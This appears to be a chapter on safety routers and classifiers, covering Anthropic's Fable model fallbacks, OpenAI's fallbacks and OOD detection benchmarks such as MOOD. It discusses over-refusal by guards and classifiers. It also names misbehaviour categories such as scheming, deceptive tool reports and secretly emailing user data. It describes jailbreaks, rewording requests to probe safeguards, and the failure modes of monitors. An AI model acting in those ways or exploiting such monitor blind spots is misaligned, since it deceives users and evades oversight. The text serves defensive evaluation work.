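A router is worth having only if it beats the best single model. A fair baseline is the model with the least harm on the training data, because an operator could have chosen it. Some comparisons instead use a hindsight baseline, the model with the least harm on the test data, which nobody can identify in advance.

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 10% of copyright requests and 30% of weapons requests, and model B's rates are the reverse. If only copyright requests are available for training, the fair baseline is A. When weapons requests arrive, A's harm rate is 30%, while the hindsight baseline, B, has a rate of 10%. Comparing a router with B is unfair because the operator couldn't have known from the training data that B would do better on weapons requests.

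The table shows average harm rates with held-out categories. For the smaller pools, Bhatti and Vaddina averaged across 200 random selections from the 44 models.

| Models in the pool | Hindsight baseline | Fair baseline | Router | Router's gain over the fair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 2.4 points |
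| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% | 3.1 points |

In every row, the router does worse than the hindsight baseline but better than the fair one. With all 44 models, no router could have beaten the hindsight baseline, because for each set of held-out requests at least one model had given no harmful answers. With random splits, the hindsight baseline was only 0.3 to 3.0 points better than the fair one, and the router beat the hindsight baseline by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

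The gains over the fair baseline are averages, and the median gain was zero at every pool size. In 82% to 91% of the combinations of a sampled pool and a held-out set, the router sent every request to the same model as the fair baseline. This happened because Bhatti and Vaddina let the training data decide how much the router should depend on the individual request. Its score for model i was

λ pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ) p̄ᵢ

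where pᵢ(x) is the predicted harm for this request and p̄ᵢ is the model's average predicted harm. At λ = 1 only the request counts. At λ = 0 the score is the same for every request, so one model answers them all. With held-out categories, the tuning chose λ = 0 every time for pools of 3, 5 and 44 models, and in four of five cases for pools of two.

The "router" in the table therefore mostly just chooses a single model. Choosing one model by its average predicted harm accounts for 98% of the gain with two models, and for all of it with larger pools. In the accounting identity from the section on deferral, the deferral rate is usually zero, so the change in errors is zero too. A perfect router choosing between two models, however, would have cut harm by about 8 points compared with the fair baseline, roughly eleven times as much as the real one did.

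Better features might help a little. A router that relied entirely on the individual request (λ = 1) would need an AUROC of about 0.68 to match the fair baseline with 44 models, and 0.79 with two. Replacing the word counts with embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC to 0.69, barely above the lower figure, but Bhatti and Vaddina didn't run a router on those embeddings. The larger embedding model would be affordable, adding only about 1.2% to the cost of the cheapest model's answer.

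Accurate predictions are of little use to a router if one model is nearly always the right choice. On AgentDojo, which tests tool-using agents against malicious instructions planted in their data, the predictions reached an AUROC of 0.88 for one type of attack, but the tuned router still sent everything to a single model. The safest models in the pool already caused so little harm that a perfect router could have reduced it by less than two points.

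### How far the result extends

The large gap between the two baselines is partly specific to HELM's harmful requests. For pairs of models on those requests, hindsight added 4.5 points with held-out categories and 0.3 with random splits. Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on six other safety datasets. Hindsight added less than one point on all six, even with groups held out. On LLMRouterBench, a general benchmark for routers, it added nothing with the full pool of 20 models, even when whole datasets were held out.

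The benefit of hindsight also depends on how answers are graded. With all 44 models, it was 11.3 points when an answer counted as harmful if either grader marked it so, but only 1.2 points when the GPT grader was used alone. For small pools, the benefit was larger under shift with each grader used separately.

The router's classifiers also learned from only a few hundred requests, far fewer than a large service could collect in a day. The experiment is convincing evidence that the choice of baseline can reverse a verdict on a router, but weaker evidence about what a well-trained safety router could achieve on a new category.

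### A guard that transferred to a new service

A more encouraging result comes from a router that reviews an AI agent's proposed actions instead of choosing between models. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to let the agent execute each action, ask the user for confirmation, or refuse. The training data came from agents using eight real programs, including a team chat, a password store and a medical records system, and from public benchmarks. The researchers held out a ninth program, the email server Mailu, so none of its tools or tasks appeared in training.

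| | Familiar test data | Mailu |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Actions it should refuse and does | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Safe actions on which it asks needlessly | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Actions it should ask about but executes | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Correct decisions by Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 80.8% |

The guard got worse mainly by becoming too cautious. Needless questions tripled, but it still refused as many dangerous actions as before. Too much caution is better than too little for an agent that can delete files, although people who are asked too often start approving actions without reading the questions.

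The last row suggests that the drop in accuracy understates the effect of the shift. Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for either test, scored eight points higher on Mailu, so Mailu's actions may be easier to judge. The guard's lead over it shrank from 18 points to less than 5. Part of the original lead probably came from learning the labelling rules, which carry over to a new program, and part from knowledge of the eight programs, which does not. The Mailu test also appears to be small. All the accuracies reported for it are consistent with a total of 198 actions, in which case the remaining lead is nine actions.

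The guard's threshold may not transfer as well as its predictions. If p_E and p_A are the probabilities it gives to executing and asking, it executes an action that it hasn't refused when

p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

Chen and colleagues found that the value of τ with the fewest errors in both directions was 0.78 for the password store, 0.50 for a database program and 0.38 for a ticketing system. An operator who adds a new program doesn't know which value suits it until someone has labelled some of its actions.

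This guard coped with unfamiliar inputs better than the HELM router, probably for two reasons. First, it receives the user's task, the agent's earlier steps and the proposed action, while the HELM router had only the text of a request. Second, the judgment it makes carries over more easily to new subjects. Deleting a mailbox is irreversible for the same reasons as deleting a patient record, but knowing which of 44 models give bad answers about copyright is little help in predicting which ones give bad answers about weapons.

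### What a fair test needs

Bhatti and Vaddina propose that evaluators state which groups of requests they hold out, choose the single-model baseline on training data alone, and report the hindsight baseline only as a reference. Evaluators should also publish the result for every request, so that others can recalculate the comparison. Harm should not be the only measure, because a router that minimises harm alone will tend to favour models that refuse too much. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

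For routers that save money, the test also needs a control with the same cost. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* shuffles the router's decisions, so each model receives the same number of requests but not the same ones. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, tested two of its own routers on three Gemini models. Both saved about 58% compared with using the most expensive model throughout. The router that compares the meaning of requests got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and did significantly better than its shuffled control. The router that scores complexity by fixed rules got 71 right and did not do significantly better than its control.

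Cloudflare's figure shows why such a control matters. Suppose the alternative to Claude Opus 5.5 were a single model that costs a tenth as much and succeeds 15 points less often. Sending a random 26% of requests to Opus and the rest to the cheaper model would cost a third as much as using Opus for everything, with a success rate 11 points lower. If a router's success rate were ten points lower, its choices would have added only one point over random routing. If the cheaper model were much weaker, the same ten-point drop would mean the router's choices had added much more.

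A fair test also needs many categories, because a large number of requests from only a few can make results look more precise than they are. HELM's 393 requests come from only seven categories, and 100 of them are about copyright. In one comparison of model pairs, the gain from hindsight was 4.1 points larger with held-out categories than with random splits. Without the copyright requests, the difference was 1.1 points.

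## Safety classifiers that switch requests to another model

The routers in the last section choose a model by price and expected quality. Some services also route requests by topic. A safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests and answers, flags anything in a restricted or sensitive category, and the system sends the request to a fallback model.

A safety classifier checks whether a request falls into a restricted category, which is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?", a very familiar question, triggered a switch when a reporter put it to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A question about tuning an imaginary musical instrument should pass because it belongs to no restricted category, even though it may resemble nothing in the training data.

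The fallback also serves a different purpose. In earlier sections, a router handed over an input because the fallback was more likely to be right. Anthropic, which makes Claude, picks a fallback that is worse at certain dangerous tasks. The ideal deferral rule still applies if expected harm replaces expected error. Let h be the chance that a request is an attempt at misuse, H the extra harm the primary model would enable compared with the fallback, and V the value that an honest user loses by getting the fallback's answer. The system should switch if

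h H > (1 − h) V

If H is 10,000 times V, the system should switch whenever h is above about 0.01%. It would switch a request with a 0.02% chance of misuse, even though 4,999 of every 5,000 people who send such a request mean no harm. If the fallback were just as useful to an attacker as the original model, H would be zero and switching would have no benefit.

### How Claude Fable switches a request

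Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Claude Mythos has fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations, while Claude Fable is for general use. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes what happens in its apps:

1. Classifiers check everything Fable reads for a request, including files, search results, stored memory and content from connected services. A document can therefore trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.
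2. If a classifier flags the request, it stops Fable, either before the answer starts or partway through.
3. For most categories, the system runs the same request again on a less capable Claude Opus model.
4. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged request is still in the conversation, Fable's classifiers may flag it again, so Anthropic suggests editing it first.

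Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the two stages of the cybersecurity check. A probe on Fable's internal activations screens all traffic. Anything it flags goes to a language model trained as a classifier, and the final decision is based on both the classifier's output and the probe's. This is a cascade like those in the section on deferral.

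Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the newer Opus models have their own classifiers. The table shows which model takes over in each category.

| Category | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
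| Development of frontier language models, such as training infrastructure | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked outright | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The choice of fallback depends on what each model can do. Anthropic considers Opus 5 weak enough at long biological research tasks to let it answer biology questions that Fable may not, but sends offensive cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. At launch, Opus 4.8 was the fallback for every category that had one, including suspected distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competitor.

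Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's programming interface (API) must request fallback to get it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a flagged request returns a successful response with "refusal" as its stop reason and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A program that checks only for error codes could mistake an empty refusal for an answer. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback or name up to three models to try in order. For about an hour after a switch, the API normally sends later turns of the conversation to the fallback without trying Fable first.

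If a classifier stops Fable mid-answer, the fallback model starts the answer over, unless the developer is streaming the output, in which case it continues from the text already sent. Like the human reviewers discussed earlier, fallback models can run out of capacity. If the fallback is overloaded or over its rate limit, the developer gets the refusal instead.

### What the fallback rate measures

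At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting sessions rather than requests. If every session had ten requests, each with an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a switch, about 4.9% of sessions would include a switch. Because the app stays on Opus after a switch, Opus would answer about 2.7% of all requests, more than five times the 0.5% that would trigger a switch on their own.

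The rate can also be much higher for some users than the average over all sessions. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the classifiers switched every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%. CSO, a security trade publication, reported that Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, saw routine defensive work such as incident response and basic forensics go to Opus 4.8 during early tests. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

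Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may unlock only the harmless requests in the margin.

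Anthropic widened its safety margin again in July, after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government had responded to the finding with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

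In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable now answers most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus.

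The 85% drop in fallbacks does not show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose a million biology requests include 100 harmful ones, and the old classifier flagged 40,000, including 99 of the harmful ones. If the new classifier flags 6,000, fallbacks fall by 85% whether those 6,000 include 99 harmful requests or only 60. Harmful requests are so rare that they barely affect the total. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. To measure one, engineers would have to run both classifiers on the same set of requests known to be harmful.

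Anthropic has published some evidence of this kind for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so Fable had often been working on the task for some time before the switch. The attempts were also undisguised, so the result provides little evidence of how well the classifiers would catch an attacker who tries to avoid detection.

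Fallbacks have continued to decline in later versions. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also reported an 85% reduction for biology, which probably refers to the August change. According to notes by the blogger dsebastien, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than 5.1. None of these figures comes with a miss rate either.

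### OpenAI's two kinds of fallback

OpenAI introduced a similar system for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. The company has since released more capable models, so the details may have changed.

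At first, OpenAI applied the checks to whole accounts rather than single requests. Someone whose account had been switched to another model could get GPT-5.3-Codex back by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests in most cases later. A monitor that checks whole accounts can combine evidence from many requests, but one mistake affects every request from the account.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the reason for verifying people. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from an attacker. The text may be identical, so no classifier that sees only the text can separate the two. In the rule above, verification lowers h for the same request. The system should switch the request if one in 2,000 people who send it is an attacker, but not if verification reduces that to one in 50,000.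 Anthropic has similar programmes for security work and the life sciences.

By September 2025, OpenAI had begun testing a safety router in ChatGPT, according to a statement by the product's head, Nick Turley (reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the router could temporarily switch from the user's chosen model to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to handle such topics with more care. The router made this decision separately for each message.

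This fallback is safer because it should give better answers, whereas Opus and GPT-5.2 are safer fallbacks because they are less capable. A person in distress benefits from being switched to the more careful model. Switching to a less capable model hinders attackers, as intended, but it also hinders honest security researchers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures that suggest how much a switch could help. Clinicians compared an updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer in those about other serious mental health problems. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparison tested only the models, not how often the router finds the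 right messages.

Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent are difficult to detect because they are so rare. OpenAI estimates that they make up 0.05% of messages. As with rare unfamiliar inputs, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of cases.

A false alarm does less harm when the fallback is a more careful model than when it is a weaker one, so a low threshold is easier to justify. The switch is still a drawback for users who prefer the model they chose. Turley made the statement in response to "strong reactions" from users of GPT-4o.

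### Complaints about false alarms

Many of Fable's critics accepted that some requests were dangerous but thought the classifiers were far too broad. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, described the range of biology questions that led to a switch as "sometimes comically" wide. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards a little too trigger-happy. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

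Anthropic's defence is that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about biology. It also argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. Both arguments are reasonable for someone who occasionally asks about proteins, but they are little help to a virologist, who effectively gets Opus instead of Fable at work.

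False alarms also complicate research on the models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers trigger so consistently that Opus handles the requests. An outside tester who ignores the label on each answer would attribute Opus's results to Fable.

### The dispute over hidden safeguards

The strongest objections concerned a safeguard that at first made Fable 5's answers worse instead of switching requests to another model. According to the original system card, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, Anthropic would limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models, and users would not see when this happened. The methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations with steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of its parameters.

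Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer.

Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a research tool in secret. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Understanding AI reported that other critics feared academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

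Unlike a visible switch, secrecy leaves users unable to tell whether a poor answer came from a hard problem, a mistake by the model or a classifier that misread the request. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company loses a source of corrections, and outsiders can't check its estimate of 0.03%.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days of the launch. Flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it passes, so making it robust takes time. Anthropic could release a hidden safeguard quickly and with few false alarms because it can be narrower. The company called choosing the hidden version for this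 reason "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But by September, it listed frontier model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gives no figures, but this suggests that a visible safeguard can work without many more false positives once engineers have had time to improve it.

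To discourage probing, Anthropic now charges for some requests that are refused before any output, including those about biology and frontier model development. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, where it doesn't claim false positive rates as low as in the charged categories. At Fable's price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 1,000 tokens each cost $100, which alone would not deter a well-funded attacker.

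OpenAI disclosed less about switches at first. ChatGPT named the active model when a user asked, which helps only users who suspect a switch. For GPT-5.3-Codex, API logs showed which model had answered, and OpenAI added an on-screen notice first to a test version of the command-line tool, with other versions to follow. Fable's apps now show a notice every time a request is switched.

Notifying users does not address objections to the restriction on AI research itself. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic was restricting others while using its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that if the aim were to slow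 AI development, the leading lab should stop using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. After the reversal, outside developers who ask Fable for help with frontier training infrastructure still get Opus, while the system card describes Anthropic's own staff using Mythos 5 in their research.

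## Unfamiliar inputs that safety classifiers miss

Safety classifiers can miss harmful requests, especially ones unlike their training examples, although most complaints about them concern harmless requests that they flag. A safety classifier is a trained model, so distribution shift can affect it just as it affects a cat-and-dog classifier. Nothing signals the failure, because a missed request gets a low risk score and the primary model answers it as usual.

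*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google DeepMind team trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most were trained only on short prompts. The team then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between whole repositories of code. A probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of these requests, because a few harmful tokens barely changed the average. A probe based on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, probably because long prompts have many more tokens that could score high by chance. A probe that used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed 3% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

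Google DeepMind's engineers could fix this problem because they knew users send long prompts, but nobody can build a test set for a kind of request they haven't thought of.

### Why these failures are hard to measure

A fair test of a safety classifier needs inputs unlike its training data. Developers often train these classifiers on large datasets they don't publish, so outsiders can't tell whether a public benchmark is new to a classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that the classifier Qwen3Guard-8B was 91% accurate on public benchmark prompts but only 34% on 145 newly written ones.

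A change in the source of inputs can be enough to make a safety classifier fail. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a ready-made detector of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) had an F1 score of 0.721 on one set of jailbreaks and 0.004 on another from a different source. Another classifier scored 0.901 on the second set, so those jailbreaks were detectable. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored zero on both sets for a different reason. Prompt injection isn't one of its 14 categories, so it was correct not to flag them.

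Some classifiers transfer much better. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector that uses seven numbers to summarise how signs of harm develop through a language model's layers. When the detector was trained on one dataset and tested on others, its F1 score fell by only 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

A classifier can also fail when the requests stay the same but the model that supplies its inputs changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, studied classifiers that use a language model's embeddings. Artificially rotating the embeddings by about one degree cut the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and the classifiers made 72% of the resulting errors with high confidence. A real model update may do less damage, but engineers should still retest the classifier after each one.

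### The MOOD benchmark

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, avoids the problem of unknown training data by including a restricted training set. MOOD trains its own classifiers on this set and tests them on seven kinds of failure that the set largely leaves out. To check this separation, MOOD uses a language model judge, which found jailbreaks, for example, in 98% of the jailbreak test set but only 3% of the classifiers' training data. The classifiers read whole conversations because most of these failures are in the model's answer, not the user's request.

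The team tried four kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) detector:

- Ensemble: five classifiers score the conversation, and the highest score counts.
- Perplexity: a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations measures how unexpected the text is.
- Mahalanobis distance: the detector measures how far the classifier's activations are from those for safe conversations.
- Stated uncertainty: an instruction-tuned language model estimates how sure it is that the conversation is acceptable.

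The ensemble simply replaces the single classifier. The team added the other scores to the classifier's own:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ is the largest value that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so choosing it requires no unfamiliar data. The team then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, for classifiers built on the language model Gemma 2 9B.

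| Test set | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks, such as encoded requests | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception, such as reporting a failed action as done | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing user data | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
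| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Manipulative advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The MOOD paper reports that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%. Even the best combination missed about three in five unfamiliar failures, including nearly all the insecure code and deceptive tool use.

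Perplexity works poorly on deceptive tool use because only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging hides them. The ensemble did slightly worse than a single classifier (29.5% on the unfamiliar sets) because its five members gave nearly the same scores. Stated uncertainty raised recall to 34.0%.

Adding OOD detection to a small classifier can improve recall as much as using a much larger classifier. With Qwen2.5 models, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a classifier about 20 times larger without them. These averages include the familiar set. With Gemma 2 models, the larger classifier had higher recall, with 40.4% for a 27-billion-parameter classifier without the detectors and 34.8% for a 2-billion-parameter classifier with both.

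Training on more varied data helped more than the detectors did. The team trained classifiers on the original data plus six of the seven unfamiliar sets, then tested each classifier on the remaining set. Recall averaged 52%, partly because some sets, such as the two kinds of deceptive tool use, resemble each other. Recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code reached only 2%.

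No independent team appears to have replicated these results. In late May 2026, the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* listed only nine baseline methods, all on Gemma 2 9B and without a named submitter. Its scores mostly match the table, but it lists the Mahalanobis combination's recall on tool deception as 17.4%, compared with 2.7% in the table. This difference makes the exact figures for that set doubtful.

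### Treating unfamiliar requests as unsafe

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), published three months before MOOD, goes further by using no classifier trained on harmful examples. Its detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags any input too far from them. When its threshold was set to catch 95% of one set of offensive messages, it also flagged 2% of safe prompts. At the same detection rate, most standard OOD detectors flagged more than 90% of safe prompts.

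However, the offensive messages were social media posts, while the safe prompts were instructions to a chatbot. The detector may have partly learned to tell posts from instructions, in which case it would flag harmless posts too. Its two versions did much worse on XSTest, a set of subtler prompts, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.68. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the detector also flagged 22% to 25% of OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky.

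### Monitoring a classifier's scores

A batch test can monitor the classifier itself. Jun Wen Leong tested this in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (June 2026, since corrected by Leong). The monitor uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic to compare a sliding window of the classifier's latest 100 or 200 risk scores with a fixed set of earlier scores. It raises an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold set on 50 streams without a shift.

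Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, published jailbreaks or text in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 test cells. The monitor succeeded in 694 of them (86.8%), meaning that it raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. Every shifted stream eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were all early or false alarms. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change, when about 40% of the window was from the new source.

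Leong cautions that the test measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The early prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would give the later ones higher scores and set off the alarm. If a classifier misclassified the harmful prompts as harmless, its scores might barely change, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

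The changes were also abrupt. In a simulation that mixed new prompts into ordinary traffic, the KS monitor reached 80% detection only when the new prompts made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which accumulates small deviations over time, could detect them at a 4% share, but took about 930 prompts. Dangerous requests usually make up much less than 4% of traffic.

After an alarm, Leong tried to adapt conformal prediction sets with a 90% coverage target by reweighting the calibration examples. The weights came from a simple model trained to tell old embeddings from new ones. For three of the four classifiers, this model separated the two groups perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the adaptation had little effect.

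Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share of sets containing the correct label on published jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong measured this improvement on only one kind of shift and did not record how many sets contained both "safe" and "unsafe". Such a set always contains the correct label, but someone else must still decide whether the input is safe.

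### What to do with an unfamiliar request

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and 100 of them are harmful in unfamiliar ways. A monitor with 39% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 39 of these and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Refusing every flagged conversation would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and few companies could have people read them all. It is more practical to first send them to a stronger or more cautious model, and keep human review for cases that remain unclear and could cause serious harm. Refusal makes sense when a mistake would be irreversible and no reviewer is available. Leong likewise recommends treating shift alarms as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for automatic enforcement.

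Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement for uncertain scores. Their system relies on the probe's score when it is very high or very low and sends the remaining 8% of prompts to a language model. It had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margin of error was wide. But the probe may give an unfamiliar attack a confidently low score, and the attack would then never reach the language model. An OOD score could help catch such attacks.

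MOOD adds a harm score to an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, so the sum can exceed the threshold because a conversation is dangerous or merely because it is unfamiliar. An operator should keep the two scores separate, because a high harm score can justify a refusal but a high OOD score alone justifies only closer review.

The second model also needs a token limit high enough for it to return a rating. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate the risk of 100 prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, the models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned no ratings, so a system that treated a missing rating as "safe" would have let every prompt through. With a limit of 500 tokens, they rated nearly every prompt.

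False alarms mainly affect people whose requests are harmless but unusual. MOOD tested this with safe conversations in Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis detector raised this to 98.4%. As with Fable's security users, an operator watching only the overall false-alarm rate could miss the problem. Swahili speakers would get refusals, slower answers or a weaker model almost every time, and human review would also reduce their privacy.

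Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its false positive rate on Swahili to 7.6% without lowering average recall. This fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem. However, the benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it doesn't test whether the retrained detector would still catch them.

One of Leong's classifiers rated 62% of harmless creative-writing prompts as unsafe. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless security questions. This difference was partly deliberate, because when they set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question.
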